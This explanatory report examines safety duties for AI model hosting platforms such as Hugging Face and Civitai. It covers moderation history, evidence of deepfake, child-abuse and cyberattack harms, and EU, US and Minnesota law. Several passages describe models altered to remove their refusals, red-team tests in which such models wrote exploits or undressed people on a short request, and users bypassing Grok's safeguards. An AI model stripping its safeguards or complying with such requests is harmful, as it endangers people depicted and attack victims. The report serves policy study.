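# Safety duties for platforms that host third-party AI models

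## What is a model hosting platform, and what can it control?

A model hosting platform is a website that stores AI models made by other people and lets the public download or run them. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosts models for text, images, sound and much else. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, call such services "model marketplaces" and define them by whether outsiders can upload models. This definition excludes Midjourney, a popular image generator, because its users can prompt its models but cannot readily upload their own versions.

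A hosting platform is an intermediary that connects the makers of AI models with users but does not make the models. Governments already give some intermediaries safety duties. For example, sellers of chemicals that can be used to make bombs or drugs may have to check their customers and report suspicious orders. Whether similar duties make sense for AI models depends first on what the platform has access to at each stage and what it can still control.

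### One model, from upload to use

Suppose a small company trains a language model. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run and alter the model. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight. To release it on Hugging Face, the company would open an account and upload the file to a repository, a folder that keeps a record of every change. The repository also holds a model card, a page that describes the model. Hugging Face intends these cards to inform users of a model's limitations and biases, but the uploader normally writes them.

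A platform starts with a model file, a description and the uploader's account. It may not have the training data, so problems with a model may emerge only after many people have begun using it, as Gorwa and Veale point out. Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans protect the downloader's computer but do not test what the model will write or draw. To judge that, platforms rely on what the uploader says about the model, which is weak evidence. Civitai, a platform for image models, promised in 2023 that staff would review certain models of real people and minors, but Gorwa and Veale found that the review seemed to start only if the uploader had ticked the relevant label.

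Other users then build on the model by training it further on new text, merging it with another model, or publishing an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what the model does. An adapter can, for example, enable an image generator to depict a particular person. Each of these derivative models is a separate upload, often from someone the original developer doesn't know. Some derivatives are made to remove the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Users call these "uncensored" models, and some are labeled "abliterated".

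The platform runs the search, tags and trending lists through which people find models, so it can make a model hard to find without deleting it. Hugging Face's content policy lists "Unranking the Content" as one of its options, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Civitai's listings are more visual, with large sample pictures for each model. These pictures help users choose a model, and they are also much easier for the platform to inspect than the file of numbers that makes up the model. By 2023 Civitai was sending every uploaded image through Amazon's image-recognition software to flag mature content.

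Users can download most models without identifying themselves. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a log that large corporate customers can buy for the models they publish. Each line records one request, with the time, the repository, the country, the region or city, and the software that made the request. It also includes a scrambled user ID if the user had logged in, or a scrambled internet address if not. Hugging Face has to handle the original IDs and addresses to scramble them, so it sees somewhat more than those customers do, but an internet address does not give the user's name. The public download counts are even less informative, because they do not separate one person's repeated downloads from downloads by many people.

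A model's author can turn on gating, which requires users to log in and request access before they can download the file. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must share their username and email address with the author, who may add further questions. The platform provides this feature, but the author decides whether to use it, and an uploader with bad intentions has no reason to do so.

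Once someone has downloaded a model, the platform has little control over that copy. It can delete its own copy and close the account, but it cannot see what the downloader does with the weights or get them back. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and allowed a short period before removing them. The technology news site 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, another hosting platform.

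In hosted inference, the model runs on the platform's or a partner's computers, and the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without downloading the model. Hugging Face offers this through small test boxes on model pages, web apps called Spaces, and paid services. Whoever runs the model could in principle read each prompt, block an answer or cut off a user halfway through. Whether they keep any record depends on their policy. On its *Security & Compliance* page, Hugging Face promises that it stores neither the request nor the response when it passes them to an outside provider, and that it keeps debugging logs, without user data, for up to 30 days. The outside providers have their own policies. A duty to report misuse would conflict with Hugging Face's privacy promise, whereas for downloaded models there is no record of use.

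### Size, money and ownership

Hugging Face hosted just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy the company, now reports more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face's own documentation lists "over 2M models", and one page gives 1.5 million datasets at the top and 500,000 public ones further down, so these figures are all rough. The two model totals imply that about 1,500 to 2,500 models have been added per day on average over the past three years, a volume that any proposal to check uploads by hand would have to address.

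Public hosting on Hugging Face is free, and the company earns its money from subscriptions, corporate accounts and computing time. Fortune (2026) notes that the paid hosting runs on Nvidia's chips. Revenue is modest for a business of this reach, at about $150 million a year according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. In its announcement, Nvidia promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia hardware. The announcement mentions safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but sets out no new rule for uploads.

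Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed news on October 28, 2026 that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The outcome also matters for safety duties, if only because one of the world's richest companies could afford checks that a firm with $150 million in revenue might not.

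Civitai, which opened in Boise, Idaho, in late 2022, is much smaller. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale wrote that it had tens of thousands of models, 25 to 30 million visits a month and reportedly fewer than ten employees. It sells memberships and an on-site currency, Buzz, which users spend to generate images. It also pays creators in Buzz when others generate images with their models. This business depends on payment companies, and in May 2025 the site lost its card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. According to Sogni, a competitor and so not a neutral source, Civitai moved mature content in April 2026 to a separate site, civitai.red, where users can pay only in cryptocurrency.

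GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is the largest platform for software development. Models are a small part of what it hosts, and they are stored among ordinary code. In China, Alibaba runs ModelScope, a general-purpose site like Hugging Face.

### How the rules arose

Hugging Face launched its hosting service with no public terms. The first terms, dated May 31, 2021, did little more than prohibit misleading, unlawful or infringing content and allow the company to remove anything it had a concern about. Gorwa and Veale trace what followed to one episode.

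In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, took an open language model called GPT-J and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 times on the same board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. One graduate student who entered harmless tweets got a racial slur on the first attempt.

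Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, commented on the model's discussion page. He disapproved of the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. The platform would then have stopped running the model but still let people download it. This would have deterred few people other than casual users, and Gorwa and Veale regard this kind of friction as a fairly limited response. The staff eventually blocked all access, although they had no content policy on which to base the decision.

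One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", and the objection has some force, because researchers who want to detect hate speech might use a model that produces it. Gorwa and Veale think models are awkward to moderate because they are both tools and content. GPT-J, the base of GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a platform that hosts such a model is to some extent also hosting the memorised text.

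Hugging Face's next policy, in August 2022, had rules for comments and discussions but left models to a "public discussion" with no stated principles. A June 2023 rewrite applied one list of rules to everything. According to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Some of the policy's rules depended on what the maker intended, others on what harm had followed, and many on whether content "promotes" something, which can refer to either intent or harm.

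A broad list also gives a platform wide discretion. In August 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Staff cited the licence of an underlying project, which forbade political uses. The company at first blacked out part of the takedown request, but after press coverage it said the request had come from the rightsholder. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar tools in 2021, and GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide.

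In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, at the request of the American recording industry. After a public outcry, it restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers. The next year it deleted demonstration code for attacking Microsoft's email servers, and security researchers protested. GitHub then drafted a policy that would have covered any malware tool in support of ongoing attacks. After consultation, it adopted a narrower rule that applies when attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Its present rule on AI tools bars projects that encourage the making of child abuse material, terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its makers market it and which sites it links to. This avoids having to test the model, but it will miss projects whose makers don't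 reveal a prohibited purpose.

Civitai began with almost no moderation. Its staff admitted on Reddit that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting contract and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023 it introduced fuller rules, including one against showing real people in any suggestive context, but models of celebrities stayed available for another two years. Civitai banned content depicting real people outright in the same month that it lost its card processor. Its announcement told users that it had to comply to stay accessible and keep paying creators. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to pressure from payment companies and new legislation.

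Hugging Face's current policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces the policy's restricted categories, which include hate speech, harassment, sexual content without consent, any sexual content involving minors, terrorist content and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Before posting a model, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists that clause under Australian users, so it may apply more narrowly than its wording suggests. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it or close the account, and reserves the right to act against further kinds of content as the technology changes.

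Platforms rely on users to spot many of the problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion, which the uploader can also read.

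## What harm has passed through these platforms?

Researchers have much better evidence about which harmful models people can get from hosting platforms than about what people do with them. They can count models and downloads on a platform's public pages, but one download may lead to thousands of images or to none, and the platform cannot see which. Someone has to read the prompts sent to a hosted service, find the images or investigate an attack to prove that a model was used, and even then the model may have come from somewhere other than the platform.

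### Sexual deepfakes

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs, the most common type of adapter. Some of the people depicted were not well known. More than a thousand models had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

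The "Celebrity" tag shows that a model depicts a real person, but not that anyone has made a sexual image with it. About 14.5% of the models also had the tag "sexy", and only 0.2% had "nude". Civitai's rules already banned suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say what the models would have produced.

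One study examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding variants with few downloads. About 2,080 were deepfake variants, which depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of the deepfake variants and Hugging Face hosted 197.

A second count gives a similar total. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 221,304 Civitai adapters and found that roughly 33,000, or about 15%, imitated particular individuals. They relied on Civitai's "person of interest" flag instead of the creators' tags. They also gathered data on more than 40 million images that users had posted, and found that the share Civitai rated as unsafe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These images are evidence of use, since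 somebody generated each one. But the ratings do not show which images depict real people, and automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

A person could make an adapter at home in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a good consumer graphics card, according to the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, so anyone determined to make one did not need Civitai. However, all the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 accounts, with an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Civitai's main contribution was probably to let a few thousand makers supply a much larger number of people who would not have trained a model themselves.

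*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) looked beyond deepfakes, searching eight platforms for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947 by May 2026. About three quarters involved sex or nudity, and more than a third copied protected characters. Many of these models would be lawful in many countries. *Monet* classed only 935 as depicting real people, but its search terms came from platform policies and would probably miss an adapter labelled only with a person's name.

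Wang and colleagues also compared a sample of 170 specialised models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Another AI system scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended, while the originals averaged 3.07. This fairly small difference suggests that the originals could already produce much of this material, although an average over many kinds of harm is weak evidence about adapters for one particular face.

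There is also some evidence of trade. One group of 668 linked models, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters, led users to a price list for custom models and a document showing 914 completed commissions. Two companies that run models for paying customers listed 3,930 of the models that Wang and colleagues identified. Neither company publishes how often customers use them.

By 2026, users no longer needed a separate adapter for each person. Image-editing models can alter a photograph on request, and many run in the browser as Spaces, the web apps on Hugging Face. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to make the person topless. Seven of the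 nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Nine models is a small sample, but they powered the tools that visitors were most likely to see first.

The same report's widely repeated figure of 3% comes from a separate audit. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In 3% of them, the Space's author had added code to check the output. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The figure leaves out any refusals built into the underlying model and anything Hugging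 Face does after a complaint, so Stan's summary that only 3% "had any moderation at all" is too broad.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin published unadvertised image-editing Spaces of their own and logged the requests for a week. They did not present the Spaces as sexual, and every user got an error message instead of an image. They collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, and a language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of those, 83%, or about 650, were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.

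This is the best evidence of attempted use on Hugging Face. However, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they do not know how many people were involved. Someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and both attempts would be counted. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable individuals. If most of the other people pictured were real, the typical victim is a private person, whom a count of celebrity adapters would miss.

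The platform matters more here than it does for downloads, because Hugging Face supplies the computing service and can switch a Space off. According to Senator Hassan's letter, the company has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, but also said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, responded with a prototype that tests Spaces automatically, and it found several that could undress people. ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.)

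Users would still have other options if these Spaces disappeared. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could produce nonconsensual nudes. Posts on Hugging Face also help people find tools elsewhere. Bouchaud and Semenzin found some that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

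### Child abuse imagery

Some requests in the AI Forensics experiment concerned children. Bouchaud and Semenzin put these at 6.7% of the sexual requests, and Bouchaud and Faddoul later put them at up to 4.5% of all requests. Both figures amount to about 50 requests in a week. The Spaces produced no images, but a working tool that complied with these requests would have produced child sexual abuse material.

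In an older case, a hosted service did produce images. Civitai's on-site image generator ran on computers managed by a supplier, OctoML. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Journalists also saw prompts that tried to generate such material. OctoML could know this because it handled the requests.

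Evidence about downloadable models is more mixed. Civitai takes part in a safety programme run by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. According to a progress report cited by Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. The researchers found no model on Civitai designed for photorealistic depictions of minors and concluded that the site appeared to enforce its rule against them well. They acknowledge, however, that people who trade in such models have strong reasons to do so privately.

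Wang and colleagues labelled 1,105 models as placing minors in sexual contexts. They relied on the models' descriptions, counted each version and copy separately, and did not distinguish drawn characters from realistic children. When they checked a sample of their classifications by hand, about one in eight harm labels was wrong. The figure is still hard to dismiss, because people had openly advertised these models on public sites. The researchers also found a chat project on GitHub that combined an uncensored language model with a pornographic image model and offered a character described as a 17-year-old girl. They did not show that anyone had used it to make illegal images.

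People use AI to make child abuse images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. An image normally carries no reliable record of where its maker got the model, so we cannot tell from this count how many of the images depended on a hosting platform. But the charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline.

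### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks also starts with a count of available models. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with a similar term, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. These were roughly 0.2% of the about 2.9 million models on the platform at the time. The tag indicates that a model will refuse fewer requests, but doesn't show whether it is good at hacking. People disagree about whether platforms should host uncensored models at all.

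Some uploaders advertise their models for attacks. One claims to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types). These claims are closer to advertising than to test results. In early October Hugging Face removed a model whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found others still available in November, and the company did not explain to him why it had removed only that one.

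Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, provide better evidence of capability. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to get into the user's computer. An attacker also needs a model that will comply, and in separate tests a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

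A 12% success rate is more serious than it may sound, because an attacker can run the model many times and needs only one working exploit. But the flaws were already known, and once a browser maker fixes a flaw, people who install the update are normally safe from it. The tests also show only what GLM-5.3 can do in an experiment, not how often criminals have succeeded with it.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it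 had seen.

Attackers use open models, but they may not depend on uncensored ones from Hugging Face. A capable group can download an original model and remove its safeguards itself, and some groups instead pay for resold access, which involves no download. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering uncensored models to everyone was "not altogether helpful". The platform probably makes the most difference to people who can run a model but can't alter one. There is no good estimate of how many attacks come from them.

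### Malicious files and biological models

A model file can also harm the person who downloads it. Some file formats can hold code as well as learned numbers, and the computer may run that code when it loads the model. In February 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with working malicious code. One gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog suspected that researchers had uploaded some of the files as experiments, and its count doesn't show how many people were harmed. The platform is central to these attacks because the victim has to trust the download.

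There is little public evidence that anyone has misused biological design models, which can propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. Developers have taken precautions anyway. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on the genomes of many species, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Someone who wanted to cause harm would still have to turn the model's output into a working organism in a laboratory, so the download would be only one of several steps that someone could interrupt.

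### The Civitai ban

Civitai is the best-documented case of a platform removing a whole class of models. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and 404 Media reported that card payments would pause from May 23.

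Civitai's ban on content depicting real people, announced on May 22, covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. It also covered fan art of a film character if the actor was recognisable. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the company had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It said it was also working on ways to verify consent, which might let some of the models return.

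Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had begun to organise an archive before Civitai's announcement, and 404 Media later found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. 404 Media's reporter started from a list that Wagner and Cetinic compiled, which included each file's hash, a digital fingerprint that stays the same when someone renames the file. He then looked up the models on a website the archivists built.

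On Hugging Face, the copies had names like "Test model" and their pages didn't show whom they depicted, so a search there for a celebrity's name would not have found them. Users found them through the archivists' website, which showed the original name and sample images and linked to the copy. Ranking the copies lower in Hugging Face's own listings would therefore do little to stop people from finding them.

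It was unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that expressly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues, who read an earlier version of the policy, thought such models probably violated a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. When journalists sent the company links to other deepfake models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

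The ban displaced some of the deleted models to other sites. The known copies on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. This is a minimum, because 404 Media checked only one platform and relied on the archivists' index. Wang and colleagues later examined 8,318 models of many harmful kinds on an archive site with no published content policy, and found that 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

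Much of that archive again depended on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Most of the repositories had no description, so visitors had little reason to report them. But a platform could feasibly investigate a few hundred accounts if someone identified them.

The same researchers describe a sudden migration, though I would be more careful with that word. Nearly four fifths of the archive's additions in April 2025 arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

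An archive can copy thousands of models in one automated batch without any uploader deciding to move. Uploaders also seem to have stayed on Civitai, where new models in the harmful categories fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another commercial site for sharing image models, soon said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment companies. Pressure from these companies can therefore affect several platforms, while a site's own rules apply only to that site. The pressure is less effective against an archive that sells nothing.

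When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. That is plausible, since most of the deleted models have not turned up on Hugging Face, and those that did are harder for a casual user to find. But the counts cover only models, so they do not show how often people downloaded the copies, how many images they made before and after the ban, or how many victims there were. The ban also had no effect on models that people had already downloaded.

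Some of the activity may also have become harder to see. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users who are learning to make their own images in private as the legal risks of sharing them grow. Counts of hosted models do not include people who train an adapter at home or upload a photograph to an editing app.

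## What does the law already require of them?

Most laws that apply to hosting platforms require them to act only once they know about a problem, usually from a notice. In 2026 Minnesota passed a stricter law, which makes a company liable for letting people use or download a tool that undresses people in photographs, whether or not the company knew. A federal appeals court has put that law on hold.

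### Knowledge and notice in the EU

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about it and acts quickly to remove it or block access once it finds out. This protection fits the storage of uploaded models well, but it fits hosted inference less well. It covers information provided by a user, and a user arguably doesn't provide an image that a model produces on the platform's own computers.

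A host that loses this protection is liable only if another EU or national law prohibits the content. Such laws clearly cover sexual images of children. An adapter is harder to classify because it can often produce both lawful and unlawful images.

Article 16 requires every host to give people an easy way to report illegal content electronically. A full notice gives the exact web address, explains why the content is illegal and normally includes the sender's name and email address. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then make a timely decision and tell the sender the result. If it restricts the content, it must also give the uploader its reasons.

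These rules work better for pictures than for models, because staff may have to run an adapter to find out what it does. A victim who wants the adapter removed would need to explain whom it depicts and which law it breaks.

Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general monitoring obligation, a duty to watch everything that users store or send. A government therefore could not order Hugging Face to search all its repositories for anything illegal. Courts can still order a host to remove particular content, and in a 2019 case against Facebook the EU's Court of Justice allowed such orders to cover identical copies. Hosts may also search voluntarily, and under Article 7 they don't lose their protection merely for doing so. Under Article 18, a host that comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the authorities.

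The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A platform that only stores other people's models does not fit that definition. It might be a "distributor", a company in the supply chain that makes an AI system available in the EU, even free of charge. But that definition refers to systems, and a file of model weights on its own is a model, not a system. A finished web app such as a Space is more likely to count as a system.

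Even then, the Act's duties for distributors mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Distributors must check, for example, that the provider has supplied the required documents and markings. Few image adapters would count as high-risk. These definitions and duties date from 2024, before the EU addressed nudification tools in its 2026 changes to the Act.

### How far does US federal law protect a host?

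Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not require the service to remove anything after a notice, so an American platform can often leave harmful material up without becoming liable for it. The protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property claims, or content that the platform helped to create.

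The US government's environmental lawsuit against eBay is a useful comparison because it concerned products, not just words. The government sued in 2023 over listings for devices that defeat vehicle emission controls, unlawful pesticides and paint removers containing a dangerous solvent. In September 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the case, largely because Section 230 protected eBay from liability for its sellers' listings. The government had pointed to the services eBay provides to sellers, but the judge did not think these made eBay responsible for what was unlawful about the goods. (A separate dispute over pill presses ended in a settlement.)

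A hosting platform could argue that its case is even stronger than eBay's, because an uploaded model consists entirely of information from someone else, while eBay's sellers shipped physical goods. Its search tools and download buttons would then resemble eBay's ordinary services to sellers. However, the eBay ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. The argument is also weaker for hosted inference, where the platform runs the model and returns a new image, because the victim can say that the platform helped create that image.

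The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a process for people to report intimate images published without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. It applies to sites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, which plausibly describes Civitai but is less certain for Hugging Face.

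The Act covers "visual depictions", and an adapter is not one, although it can produce thousands of them. A platform could therefore delete every sample picture on a model's page within 48 hours and leave the model available for download.

California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets victims and public prosecutors sue people and businesses that knowingly facilitate, or recklessly help with, making or sharing sexual deepfakes. If a company supplies a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, and keeps supplying it for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of this, the law presumes that the company has broken it. This would fit a platform that supplies computing power to an undressing app and ignores warnings about it, but it fits a platform that stores one adapter among millions of files much less well.

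In September 2026 a group of senators from both parties called for the law to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the "makers and users" of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A platform that only stores models is neither a maker nor, in the ordinary sense, a user. One that runs them for customers might count as a user, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

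### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, applies even if no one has sent the platform a notice. It covers anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service", according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*. They must not let a user "access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one for a user. The law also bans advertising these services.

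The law defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person shown. Intimate parts include the breasts, buttocks and inner thighs, so the ban covers more than full nudity. The text has no exception for people who consent to the alteration or for safety researchers who test such tools on photographs of real people.

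Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At that maximum, 300 unlawful downloads would cost a platform $150 million, about as much as Hugging Face earns in a year. A court could set a much lower penalty. If either side resides in Minnesota, people depicted in the images can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

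The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in shaping the result. Davis and Pampuch's *Nudification technology* (2026), a nonpartisan summary for state legislators, describes the exemption as covering software that needs a human creator to direct and control the output. Traditional photo-editing software would normally qualify, because the user has to paint or assemble the fake body.

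The exemption probably matters more to hosting platforms than any other part of the law. A Space that undresses someone after a six-word request clearly does not qualify. A downloadable adapter is a harder case, because the user must install other software, combine the adapter with a suitable base model and write a prompt. That takes some technical knowledge, but many people do it by following a tutorial, and the model still draws the body. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), says the law targets tools that "automate the creation of images and videos". On that reading, an adapter might well fall under the ban.

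It is also unclear whether a platform "owns or controls" a model that someone else uploaded. The platform controls its own website and can delete the file. But the user nudifies the picture later, on another computer, with software the platform may have had nothing to do with. The word "download" suggests that legislators wanted to cover more than online services, although they may have been thinking only of companies that distribute their own apps.

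The Minnesota law expressly preserves the protections of Section 230. A hosting platform could therefore argue that Section 230 bars the state from holding it liable for information from its users. This defence is less suited to a company that runs its own image generator, so a ruling about such a company may not settle whether the defence protects hosts.

### The First Amendment challenge

Elon Musk's xAI, the company now challenging the law, does run its own generator, Grok Imagine, which creates and edits pictures. xAI sued Minnesota on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the company called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that single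 out speech because of its content.

xAI also objects that the law imposes strict liability, which means liability without any need to prove knowledge or intent. As Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the company says that the only thing that matters is whether a user managed to make a covered image. xAI says that it forbids such images, has "rigorous protections" against them and has sued users who got round its safeguards. Under the law as written, those efforts would not be a defence.

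The Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because a company that makes a tool for other people's expression cannot claim the protection that a newspaper or a political campaign has. The office also argues that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a product may have a certain feature. It cites a 2026 appeals court decision about computer code for 3D-printed guns, in which the plaintiff had not alleged that the code was expressive. That precedent could matter for model weights, but it is narrow because another plaintiff could make that allegation.

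xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota also points out that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of children or obscene material, and argues that the same is true of sexual images made without consent. It adds that the law's realism requirement excludes parody. These are good reasons not to strike down the entire law, but they don't settle whether a state may punish a company that tried to prevent the images and failed.

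In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Without that requirement, the Court reasoned, booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A platform with millions of models has a similar problem, and inspecting a model is harder than reading a book. The comparison is weaker for a small number of popular apps that the platform runs and promotes itself.

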